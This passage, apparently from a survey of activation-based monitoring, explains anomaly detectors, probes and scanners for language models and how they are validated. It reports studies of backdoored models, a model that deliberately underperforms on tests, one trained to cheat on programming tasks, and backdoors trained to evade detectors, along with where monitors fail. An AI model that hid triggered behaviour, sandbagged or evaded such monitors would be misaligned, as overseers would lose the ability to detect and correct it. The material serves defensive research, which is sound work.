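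In the main test of prediction, the model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received one of 440 harmful requests. Its position on the axis in the first turn correlated 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, which is 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed positions near the Assistant end. Positions far from it were ambiguous, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away but only the demon was especially harmful. Distance from the Assistant is therefore more useful for choosing which cases to examine than for identifying harmful ones. The role instruction was still in the prompt at the second turn, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the axis would add for someone who had read that instruction.

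The researchers then intervened with *activation capping*, which changes an activation vector $h$ only when its projection on the axis falls below a floor $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2 units of $v$. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. The best settings used eight consecutive layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, with the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in the role-play and ordinary answers combined.

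Without capping, prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new ones. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of distress instead of encouraging suicidal thoughts.

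Moving activations along the axis changes behaviour, so the axis is more than a correlate of role-play. A departure from the Assistant end is not necessarily an impairment, since a user may legitimately ask for a ghost story. The conversations used simulated users, and the three models were much less capable than frontier models and were run without a reasoning mode, so it is unclear whether the same axis is as useful in the systems most people talk to.

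## Detecting unusual states without labelled examples

Even the Assistant Axis required researchers to think of 275 roles for a model to play. When researchers can't name the state in advance, they usually fit a statistical description to activations from a reference set and score each new case by how poorly the description fits it.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest description consists of the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector $x$ is then

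$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Take the chatbot's copying and request features, each standardised to a variance of 1. In normal operation the chatbot copies mainly when someone asks it to, so suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9. At the point (2, 2), both features are two standard deviations above average, as when a user asks for a chorus again. At (2, −2), the chatbot copies just as much although the request feature is far below average. Both points lie $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$ from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

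$$d(2,2) = \sqrt{\frac{4+4-7.2}{0.19}} \approx 2.1, \qquad d(2,-2) = \sqrt{\frac{4+4+7.2}{0.19}} \approx 8.9.$$

The two features usually rise and fall together, so normal cases vary widely in that direction, with a standard deviation of 1.38. In the direction where one rises and the other falls, the standard deviation is only 0.32, so the same step of 2.83 is about nine standard deviations. If the features follow a normal distribution, about one normal case in eight has a larger distance than (2, 2), and practically none has a larger distance than (2, −2). The distance therefore separates the loop from normal cases without any examples of loops.

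But a departure in any direction raises the score. The point (−2, 2), where the user asks for repetition and the chatbot does not copy, also scores 8.9, so the score alone cannot distinguish a loop from a refusal to repeat.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, show that ranking cases by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a normal distribution fitted to the reference set, because

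$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}d(x)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

They fitted such a distribution to each layer of three small language models as the models read ordinary English, then scored new sentences against it. In the lower layers, rare words scored as outliers. Grammatical errors began to raise the score at an earlier layer than errors of meaning, such as a house eating a sandwich. Implausible sentences, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not stand out at any intermediate layer, although the models' final outputs handled them about as well as the other errors.

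A high score therefore means that the activations differ from the reference set. Neither a high score nor a low one is enough to tell whether something harmful is happening.

### The trouble with thousands of dimensions

A shift of five standard deviations in one feature is easy to detect by distance when there are two features, but hard when there are thousands. Suppose a state shifts one of 4,096 independent features by that amount. The squared distance of a normal case from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and the shift adds only 25. Detecting the state by distance would give an AUROC of about 0.58, while a supervised probe that had learned which feature shifts would exceed 0.999.

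The covariance matrix, with its 8.4 million distinct entries, is also hard to estimate, and errors in it badly distort distances because the formula divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose the features are independent, each with a variance of 1, and a researcher estimates the matrix from 8,192 examples. The estimated variances along different directions will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and the directions whose variances are most underestimated will influence the score most. New normal cases will also have squared distances about twice as large as those of the cases used for fitting, so a threshold based on the fitting data would raise far too many false alarms.

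Li and colleagues found that their detector stopped improving after about 1,000 sentences. That is roughly 15,000 tokens, or 20 for each of the 768 dimensions in their vectors. At the same ratio, a model with 4,096 dimensions would require about 80,000 vectors. That many are easy to collect if each token counts as a case, but much harder if each case is a whole conversation.

*Shrinkage* adds a constant to the diagonal, as with the linear discriminant, but also scales down the estimate itself:

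$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar v I,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance, $\bar v$ the average variance of the features and $I$ the identity matrix. This raises the smallest estimated variances and lowers the largest. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ from the data. In the chatbot example, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 would reduce the correlation from 0.9 to 0.72 and change the two distances from 2.1 and 8.9 to 2.2 and 5.3. The loop still stands out, though less. With an $\alpha$ of 1, both distances would be 2.83 again.

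*Projection* measures distance along only a few directions, usually the leading principal components, so there are fewer variances to estimate. Here too, it can discard the signal. In the example, keeping only the first component would leave the chorus's score at 2.1 and make the loop's exactly zero, the most normal score possible.

Pooling can also hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that two token sequences can have the same average even when their tokens are very different. If a feature stays near zero throughout a normal reply but swings between 3 and −3 in an abnormal one, both replies average about zero, so no distance computed from the averages can separate them. *AP-OOD* uses attention pooling instead of a plain average.

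### Normal activity with several forms

A single mean describes the reference set poorly when normal operation takes several forms. If half the set is programming and half is poetry, the mean lies between them, and a case at that point has a distance of zero from it even if no normal reply is nearby.

A *Gaussian mixture model* fits several normal distributions, each with its own mean, covariance and share of the data, and scores a case by how improbable it is under the whole mixture. Each component has fewer examples from which to estimate its covariance, so the estimates are less reliable than for a single distribution.

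The *local outlier factor* needs no covariance matrix. It stores the reference vectors, finds the nearest neighbours of a new case, and divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the new case. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value means that the case is in a sparser region than its neighbours. A reply slightly outside a tight cluster of near-identical programming answers can therefore score higher than one farther from a loose cluster of poems.

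### The quirky models and the name leak

ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection needed a test in which researchers knew when a model's processing was unusual, and Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model following it would accept 35 + 48 = 93 and reject 35 + 48 = 83.

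The detector's reference set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each question set. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model's answers to easy questions but needs to know whether to trust it on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer, combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. The average AUROC was 0.95.

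However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues fixed this in their 2025 study by using 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With this change, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B's activations performed no better on any set of questions except modular addition, and often performed much worse. The original 0.95 was therefore probably too optimistic.

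The repair may be incomplete, because the models saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and had to learn which kind each one was. Their activations may therefore still mark a name as Bob-like before any faulty reasoning begins. The detectors also worked about equally well on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the answers differed. This similarity is consistent with detecting an unusual mode of processing rather than a wrong answer, but it would also occur if the detector had found a marker for the name.

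### How the detectors performed

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of internal features and scoring methods. The table shows the average AUROC for the main ones.

| Internal features | Scoring method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
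| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| SAE latents | Number never active in trusted data | – | 0.74 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Probe output | 0.64 | – |

Attribution features estimate how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if an attention head's activations were replaced by their average or similarly altered. They come closer than raw activations to ARC's idea of checking the reasons for an output. On average they did no better than raw activations, but they sometimes worked modestly well where raw activations were useless.

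Quantum entropy, the best method, also uses the unlabelled test questions. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test batch varies more. Bob's questions were common in the test batch and all followed one rule, so they produced a clear extra direction of variation. EleutherAI, the research group behind both quirky-model studies, notes that this advantage might disappear if a system had many different kinds of anomaly with only a few examples of each. The method also needs a batch of test data, so it cannot catch the first failure as it happens.

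Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Johnston and colleagues also averaged over all detectors for each set of questions, which gave 0.86 on Mistral and 0.93 on Llama for addition. Questions about whether a city's population exceeds a given number gave 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, which is no better than chance. Judging the sentiment of a text gave about 0.5 on both.

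Some of the detectors' failures on Llama can be explained by the model having barely learned to behave differently for Bob in several tasks. But the detectors also failed on population and sentiment, where it had learned to do so. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls Llama "unambiguously quirky" even on the difficult data sets and concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalies that these methods would not reliably detect.

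Changing the detector had limited benefit, as the three detectors largely succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new SAE latents. In EleutherAI's earlier account of the Mistral experiments, measuring Mahalanobis distance only along the leading principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80. This is expected if some of the signal lies in directions in which normal activations vary little.

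Hard questions also look unusual compared with easy ones, even when the model answers them honestly, so a threshold set on easy questions could flag many of Alice's hard ones. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's middle-layer activations for the population questions and found that Alice and Bob separated along the first principal component, while easy and hard questions separated along the second. This shift does not affect AUROC much, because AUROC compares hard questions with other hard questions. Mallen and colleagues had already warned that the shift might make choosing a threshold difficult. The science questions were an extreme case, since over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data.

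No detector worked across all models and tasks, so Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests. Their tasks were simple and the anomalies artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how the same detectors would perform on a real failure.

### Describing safe activity in larger models

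In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to six models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they recorded activations at the last token of its responses to about 206,000 safe examples. They then tested whether unsafe cases stood out, using requests for harmful content, hateful language, and adversarial attacks meant to get round safety training.

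The method relies on *local sparsity*, the idea that similar inputs activate mostly the same few SAE latents. The SAEs typically have 16,384 latents, with about 100 active at a time. A clustering algorithm groups the safe examples, and the method keeps only the latents that are active most often across the safe set. It scores a new case by summing the absolute differences between the case's values on those latents and the centre of the nearest cluster. A second version learns a separate selection of latents and a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster, then scores a case by how poorly the adjusted SAE reconstructs its activations.

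The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column is the share of unsafe cases caught at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged here from the figures for each model.

| Method | Labelled unsafe examples? | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Most frequent latents | No | 0.904 | 47% |
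| Latents learned per cluster | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |

On each of these models, the best unsupervised method scored about 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC below the supervised probe. Chen and colleagues consider this gap acceptable because the unsupervised methods don't require knowing the unsafe cases in advance. The gap looks larger at a fixed false-alarm rate, where the probe catches 94% of unsafe cases and the unsupervised methods catch between about half and two thirds. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, no unsupervised method reached an AUROC of 0.80.

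The two standard methods perform almost as well as the new ones, which suggests that a simple detector may be enough but makes it less clear that success depends on local sparsity. Chen and colleagues suggest that successful methods exploit this structure even when their designers did not intend it. They have evidence that the structure exists. In LLaMA3-8B, 22 principal components covered 90% of the variation in a typical cluster's most active latents. Restricting the score to frequent latents also helped considerably on the two largest models, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 on gpt-oss-20b. But when they took the more local approach of choosing the frequent latents separately for each cluster, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790.

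The safe examples used for fitting included the safe portions of the benchmarks that supplied the unsafe cases. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the reference set. With these among the normal cases, the AUROC of the frequent-latents method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so a randomly chosen harmless case was more likely than not to score higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

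They fixed this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, which raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. This works because unsafe and unfamiliar harmless cases tend to fall into different clusters. However, the method then uses labels. The labelled cases also came from the same sources as the test cases, so a third kind of harmless text could cause the same problem.

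### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

Few operators have 206,000 vetted examples. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a detector that needs 200. It looks at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and measures how the residual stream changes from each layer to the next:

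$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of $\delta_\ell$ over the 200 examples. The score $s_\ell$ is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, so it requires only 4,096 variances. The detector then standardises the scores from all the layers and combines them in a second Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations between layers. For a 32-layer model, this requires a covariance matrix with 528 distinct entries, which Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage can estimate from 200 examples. To set the threshold, Min and colleagues score each example with a covariance matrix fitted to the other 199, which avoids most of the bias from scoring the fitting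 data.

They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against three kinds of attack. A *backdoor* is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get round safety training, and a *prompt injection* hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email. The detector caught 92% to 100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks and every prompt injection that used ordinary text. On two models, fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks succeeded. The largest deviations came in early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for injections and mostly later layers for backdoors, which is a reason to monitor all layers.

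The false positive rate in the backdoor tests was 12.5% to 15.7%, above the 10% target. At that rate, about one normal request in seven would get a refusal, far too many for most services. The 200 examples must also match the intended use, because a set of general instructions did not work as a reference for email or programming questions.

A control test shows how difference from ordinary inputs can be confused with harm. When Min and colleagues submitted harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, the detector flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Such requests are rare among ordinary instructions, so the detector may be responding to their subject, whether or not the model would have complied.

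The detector also fails when the reference set already contains the backdoor behaviour. In two of the 56 combinations of model and backdoor, faulty training made the model show this behaviour on clean inputs as well. Over three quarters of the attacks then got through, because triggered activations closely resembled the "normal" ones. Min and colleagues leave these two cases out of their main averages. Including them raises the share of successful attacks from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama and from 1.3% to 6.8% on the larger Qwen model.

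An attacker who knows about the detector can train a backdoor to keep the distance small. Moderate pressure made no difference in three tests on Llama, but under the strongest pressure one type of backdoor succeeded 76.5% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how far trusted data account for the model's behaviour on a new case, instead of measuring distances between activations. It uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of individual examples on a model's output. The paper reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 for language-model backdoors, even where attackers had disguised the activations. Its evidence on other anomalies is preliminary.

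### Comparing a suspect model with an anchor

Checking a whole model for anomalies requires a reference from outside that model, because any fault it has always had would otherwise count as normal. But even two healthy models can have quite different activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) removes most of this difference before looking for anomalies.

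They start with a suspect model and a public *anchor* model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger of a hidden behaviour, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. They then give both models a new prompt $x$ and add up their disagreement over the layers:

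$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\!\left(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right).$$

An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so the method is useful only if prompts similar to the trigger also score highly. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. One model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and the group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor reading the highest-scoring groups would have had a good idea of what to investigate.

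The method's rankings were well above chance for all eight models with backdoors. The method also worked on a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, where multiple-choice questions stood out strongly. The evidence is weaker for a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. Prompts about grading ranked first, but nearly all of that model's extra training had concerned grading, so the method may have detected the training rather than the cheating. The results for political censorship in two Chinese models were modest, and for DeepSeek none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant.

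Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection and report that it could not do so without losing its function. In one setting, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%.

The method misses behaviour that has no narrow trigger. If the suspect behaves badly on ordinary prompts, the anchor learns to imitate that too, and the difference between them disappears. A trigger that is an arbitrary password has no neighbouring topics that would reveal it. Two models may also disagree about sensitive requests only because different companies trained them to refuse differently. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and state that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

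### Google's scanner for altered safety training

The Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) looks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training, without asking the model to answer anything harmful. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found over 8,000 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The modified models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

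The scanner gives a model harmful and harmless content and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are, in standard deviations. Safety training tends to increase this separation, so a small separation suggests that the training is missing. A second check compares the direction of the separation with the expected direction. The scanner needs no examples of the suspect model misbehaving, but it is only partly unsupervised, because the content is labelled and the threshold comes from models whose history is known.

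The claims became more cautious over the year. In April, the first preprint, *AMS* (2026), presented the scanner as a way to verify whether a model is safe to deploy and reported separations of 4 to 8 standard deviations in safe models. The later *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested 14 model configurations, setting the threshold for each from the other 13, and classified 10 correctly. With so few models, the true accuracy could be from about 45% to 88%. The separation for a single model is also uncertain, with a typical 95% interval 3.4 standard deviations wide.

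The paper distinguishes four kinds of modification. "Abliteration" here means editing a model's weights to remove the direction associated with refusing requests.

| Modification | Separation in the example | Direction | Does the scanner detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | 0.5 to 1.4 | – | Yes, by separation |
| Abliteration that reduces the separation | 3.3 | Strongly rotated | Yes, by separation |
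| Abliteration that leaves the separation intact | 4.5 | Slightly rotated | Yes, by direction |
| Fine-tuning of behaviour | 5.5 | Unchanged | No |

The example of the last kind, a model called DarkIdol, complied with 97% of harmful requests even though its activations separated harmful from harmless content more clearly than those of the other modified examples. It apparently still represented the difference but no longer acted on it. Across all 14 configurations, those with greater separation tended to comply less, but the correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* therefore advises against using the scanner alone to judge whether a model is safe, and suggests examining the model's output layers or testing its behaviour directly.

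## Testing whether the classifier works

The accuracy of Google's scanner is uncertain mainly because the researchers had only 14 models to test it on. But even a classifier that scores well on thousands of cases can fail in use, because the test cases were too similar to the training cases or because it detects something that accompanies the state rather than the state itself. Each of the following tests reveals a different error.

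| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Split the data by source, topic and prompt | The classifier recognises near-copies of training cases |
| Choose the layer and threshold without the test data | The reported score is the luckiest of many attempts |
| Shuffle the labels | The score is no better than chance |
| Train on a control task | The classifier has memorised its inputs |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The activations add nothing to the words |
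| Measure detection at a low false positive rate | False alarms outnumber real ones |
| Compare predicted with observed frequencies | A score of 0.9 does not mean 90% |
| Steer along the direction, or remove it | The direction has no influence on behaviour |

### Keeping related cases together

Most data sets contain groups of related cases, such as ten replies to the same prompt or an honest and a deceptive version of one text. If researchers assign individual cases to training and test data at random, members of the same group end up in both sets, and the classifier can score well by recognising the group.

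*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an error of this kind in its first version. The classifier predicted which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies gave two rows, the difference between their activations and the same difference with its sign reversed, so a classifier that had learned one row automatically got the other right. Its accuracy was 84.5% when rows were split randomly between the training and test sets. Keeping both rows of a pair in the same set lowered this to between 56.5% and 61.5%, depending on how the replies were truncated.

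Leakage can also make a classifier look worse than it is, so a score far below chance is a reason to check the split. In the same study, another classifier scored single replies, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. The classifier tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong, and its accuracy was 21.75%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar case, where accuracy at one layer was 24% with a split by row and 56% with a split by example.

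Training and test data should be split by the largest unit that could give away the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe questions ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). He sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing one kind of safe prompt (two kinds in two of the groups) and its unsafe counterpart. He tested on each group after training on the other seven, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing which uses of "kill" were harmless.

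Splitting by group does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem together and found AUROCs within 0.003 of those from an ordinary split, in all five models. It also trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth, which shows whether a classifier has learned more than the signs of particular errors.

Even a careful train-test split fails if the two classes come from different sources, because formatting then reveals the label in both sets. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats any near-perfect score as a sign of leakage. In its caption data, formatting both classes identically lowered the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.730.

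Related cases also make a score look more certain than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single answers. Cross-validation has a similar problem that resampling doesn't fix. Any two of Tsatsos's eight training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight results are not independent. He warns that intervals computed from them are too narrow.

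### Choosing the layer and threshold inside the training data

Suppose a classifier performs no better than chance at all 32 layers of a model, and a researcher tests each layer on 50 positive and 50 negative cases. Each AUROC would have an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 32 AUROCs would average 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the highest AUROC is actually inflated by less than this, but also trying several pooling methods and penalties inflates it further.

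The remedy is to make every choice without looking at the test data. Tsatsos did this with *nested cross-validation*. At every layer, he trained a simple classifier on six of the seven training groups, scored it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. He then fitted the final classifier at the layer with the best average score and tested it on the eighth group, which had played no part in the choice. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which group he left out for testing, so the best layer was not a stable property of the model.

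With more data, it is simpler to use a separate portion for each step. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used 40% of their examples to fit a direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for a single final test.

### Comparing with shuffled labels

A *permutation test* measures how high a score chance alone can produce. The researcher assigns the labels to the cases at random, repeats the whole procedure, records the score $T_b$, and does this $B$ times. If the real score is $T$, then

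$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B},$$

where the numerator counts the shuffles that did at least as well.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shows why comparing a classifier's score with scores from shuffled labels matters for small data sets. It fitted classifiers to the internal representations of a neural network that processes recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The AUROC for distinguishing two kinds of dementia was 0.670. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and nine of 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real labels, so $p = 10/101$, or 0.099. For distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, the AUROC was 0.860 and no shuffle matched it, so $p = 1/101$, or 0.0099, the smallest value 100 shuffles can produce.

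The shuffled runs must repeat every choice made with the real labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, picks the best layer again in every shuffle. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of human health data, the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded rose from 0.676 to 0.715 when the choice of model was repeated. A result of 0.70 would have been significant under the first threshold but not the second. The same rule applies to canonical correlation, which finds strong links even in noise.

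Researchers also have to shuffle the labels of related examples as a group. If ten replies to one prompt share a label, giving each reply its own random label makes the shuffled data harder to fit than the real data, so the real score looks better than it should.

Passing the shuffled-label test shows only that the activations are related to the labels in some way. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), classifiers of attempts to extract hidden prompts scored close to 0.50 after retraining on shuffled labels. This rules out memorised samples as the reason for their scores with the real labels. The test would not show whether a classifier relied on a difference in length or topic between the classes, because shuffling removes the labels' link to length and topic as well as to the property being studied.

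### Control tasks

A flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling of inputs that it can tell apart, whether or not the model represents the property being labelled. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this effect with a second, meaningless task. For the real task, they trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the classifier has to memorise each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

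| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear classifiers were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

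*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to current language models. Its classifiers predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by recognising a vector's position. One control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the vectors and success. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis scored higher than the second control, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

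A researcher could easily use the second control to check whether a loop detector only measures conversation length, by shuffling the labels among conversations of equal length. A detector that only measured length would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they give each word a fixed random tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for the control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for the control task, because one method reached 74.5% accuracy on it even though the paper's other tests suggested the method was unusually selective. Activations identify the word, so a high control score partly reflects the activations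 and not just the classifier's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing classifiers on the same activations than as an absolute measure.

### Comparing with a classifier that reads only the text

If the text alone is enough to predict the label, recording activations is unnecessary. The usual baseline is a classifier trained on word counts, with the same train/test split as the activation classifier. This baseline would have exposed the name leak in the first quirky-model test.

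*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran this comparison on classifiers that detect malicious requests. Activation classifiers were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but classifiers that used only word counts were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one such set, the activation classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still marked 79% of the harmless versions as malicious. When the researchers reworded these versions, it marked only 4%. The classifier had learned the typical phrasing of requests in the malicious data sets, which explains why classifiers like it failed on new data.

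On XSTest, where the alarming words appear in both classes, Tsatsos's best text classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for activation classifiers across four models. On OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the activation classifiers 0.669 to 0.840. The size of the activation classifiers' advantage depends on the data set, and for Llama it nearly disappeared on OR-Bench.

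Averages can hide such differences. Sadhu and colleagues tested a direction for detecting rule violations on 11 data sets, leaving each out of the fitting in turn. The direction and word counts both had an average AUROC of 0.728. But on a data set of regulatory cases with the stated outcomes removed, the direction scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while on legal questions the direction scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865. When they deleted or replaced the rule that each case was supposed to break, detection accuracy stayed the same, so the direction was responding to cases that look like violations, regardless of the rule. Editing the one part of the input that should matter is a useful test for any classifier, because it needs no labelled failures.

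For states that develop during a response, comparing activations with a text baseline can show when the activations start to carry extra information. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model decides to intervene, found that activations recorded before the model reasoned were only modestly better than the prompt's words, while those recorded after reasoning were much better. A fair baseline for the later measurement would also have to include the reasoning, since the activations depend on it. The language models that McKenzie and colleagues used as monitors, some fine-tuned and some only prompted, are a stronger baseline than word counts. If a language model reading the conversation detects the state just as well, the remaining argument for using activations is that they take less computation.

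### How the definition of the label moves the score

Researchers can raise an AUROC without improving the classifier by leaving out difficult cases. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, for example, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked whether an AI agent, a model that searches for information and acts in several steps, settles on an approach before it finishes. Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions ten times each, producing 988 usable runs. For each question, Mehta and Datta measured how similar the runs' activations were at the fourth step and how much the runs varied in length. The analysis included only the 94 questions with enough activations at that step, so the sample size is 94 questions, not 988 runs.

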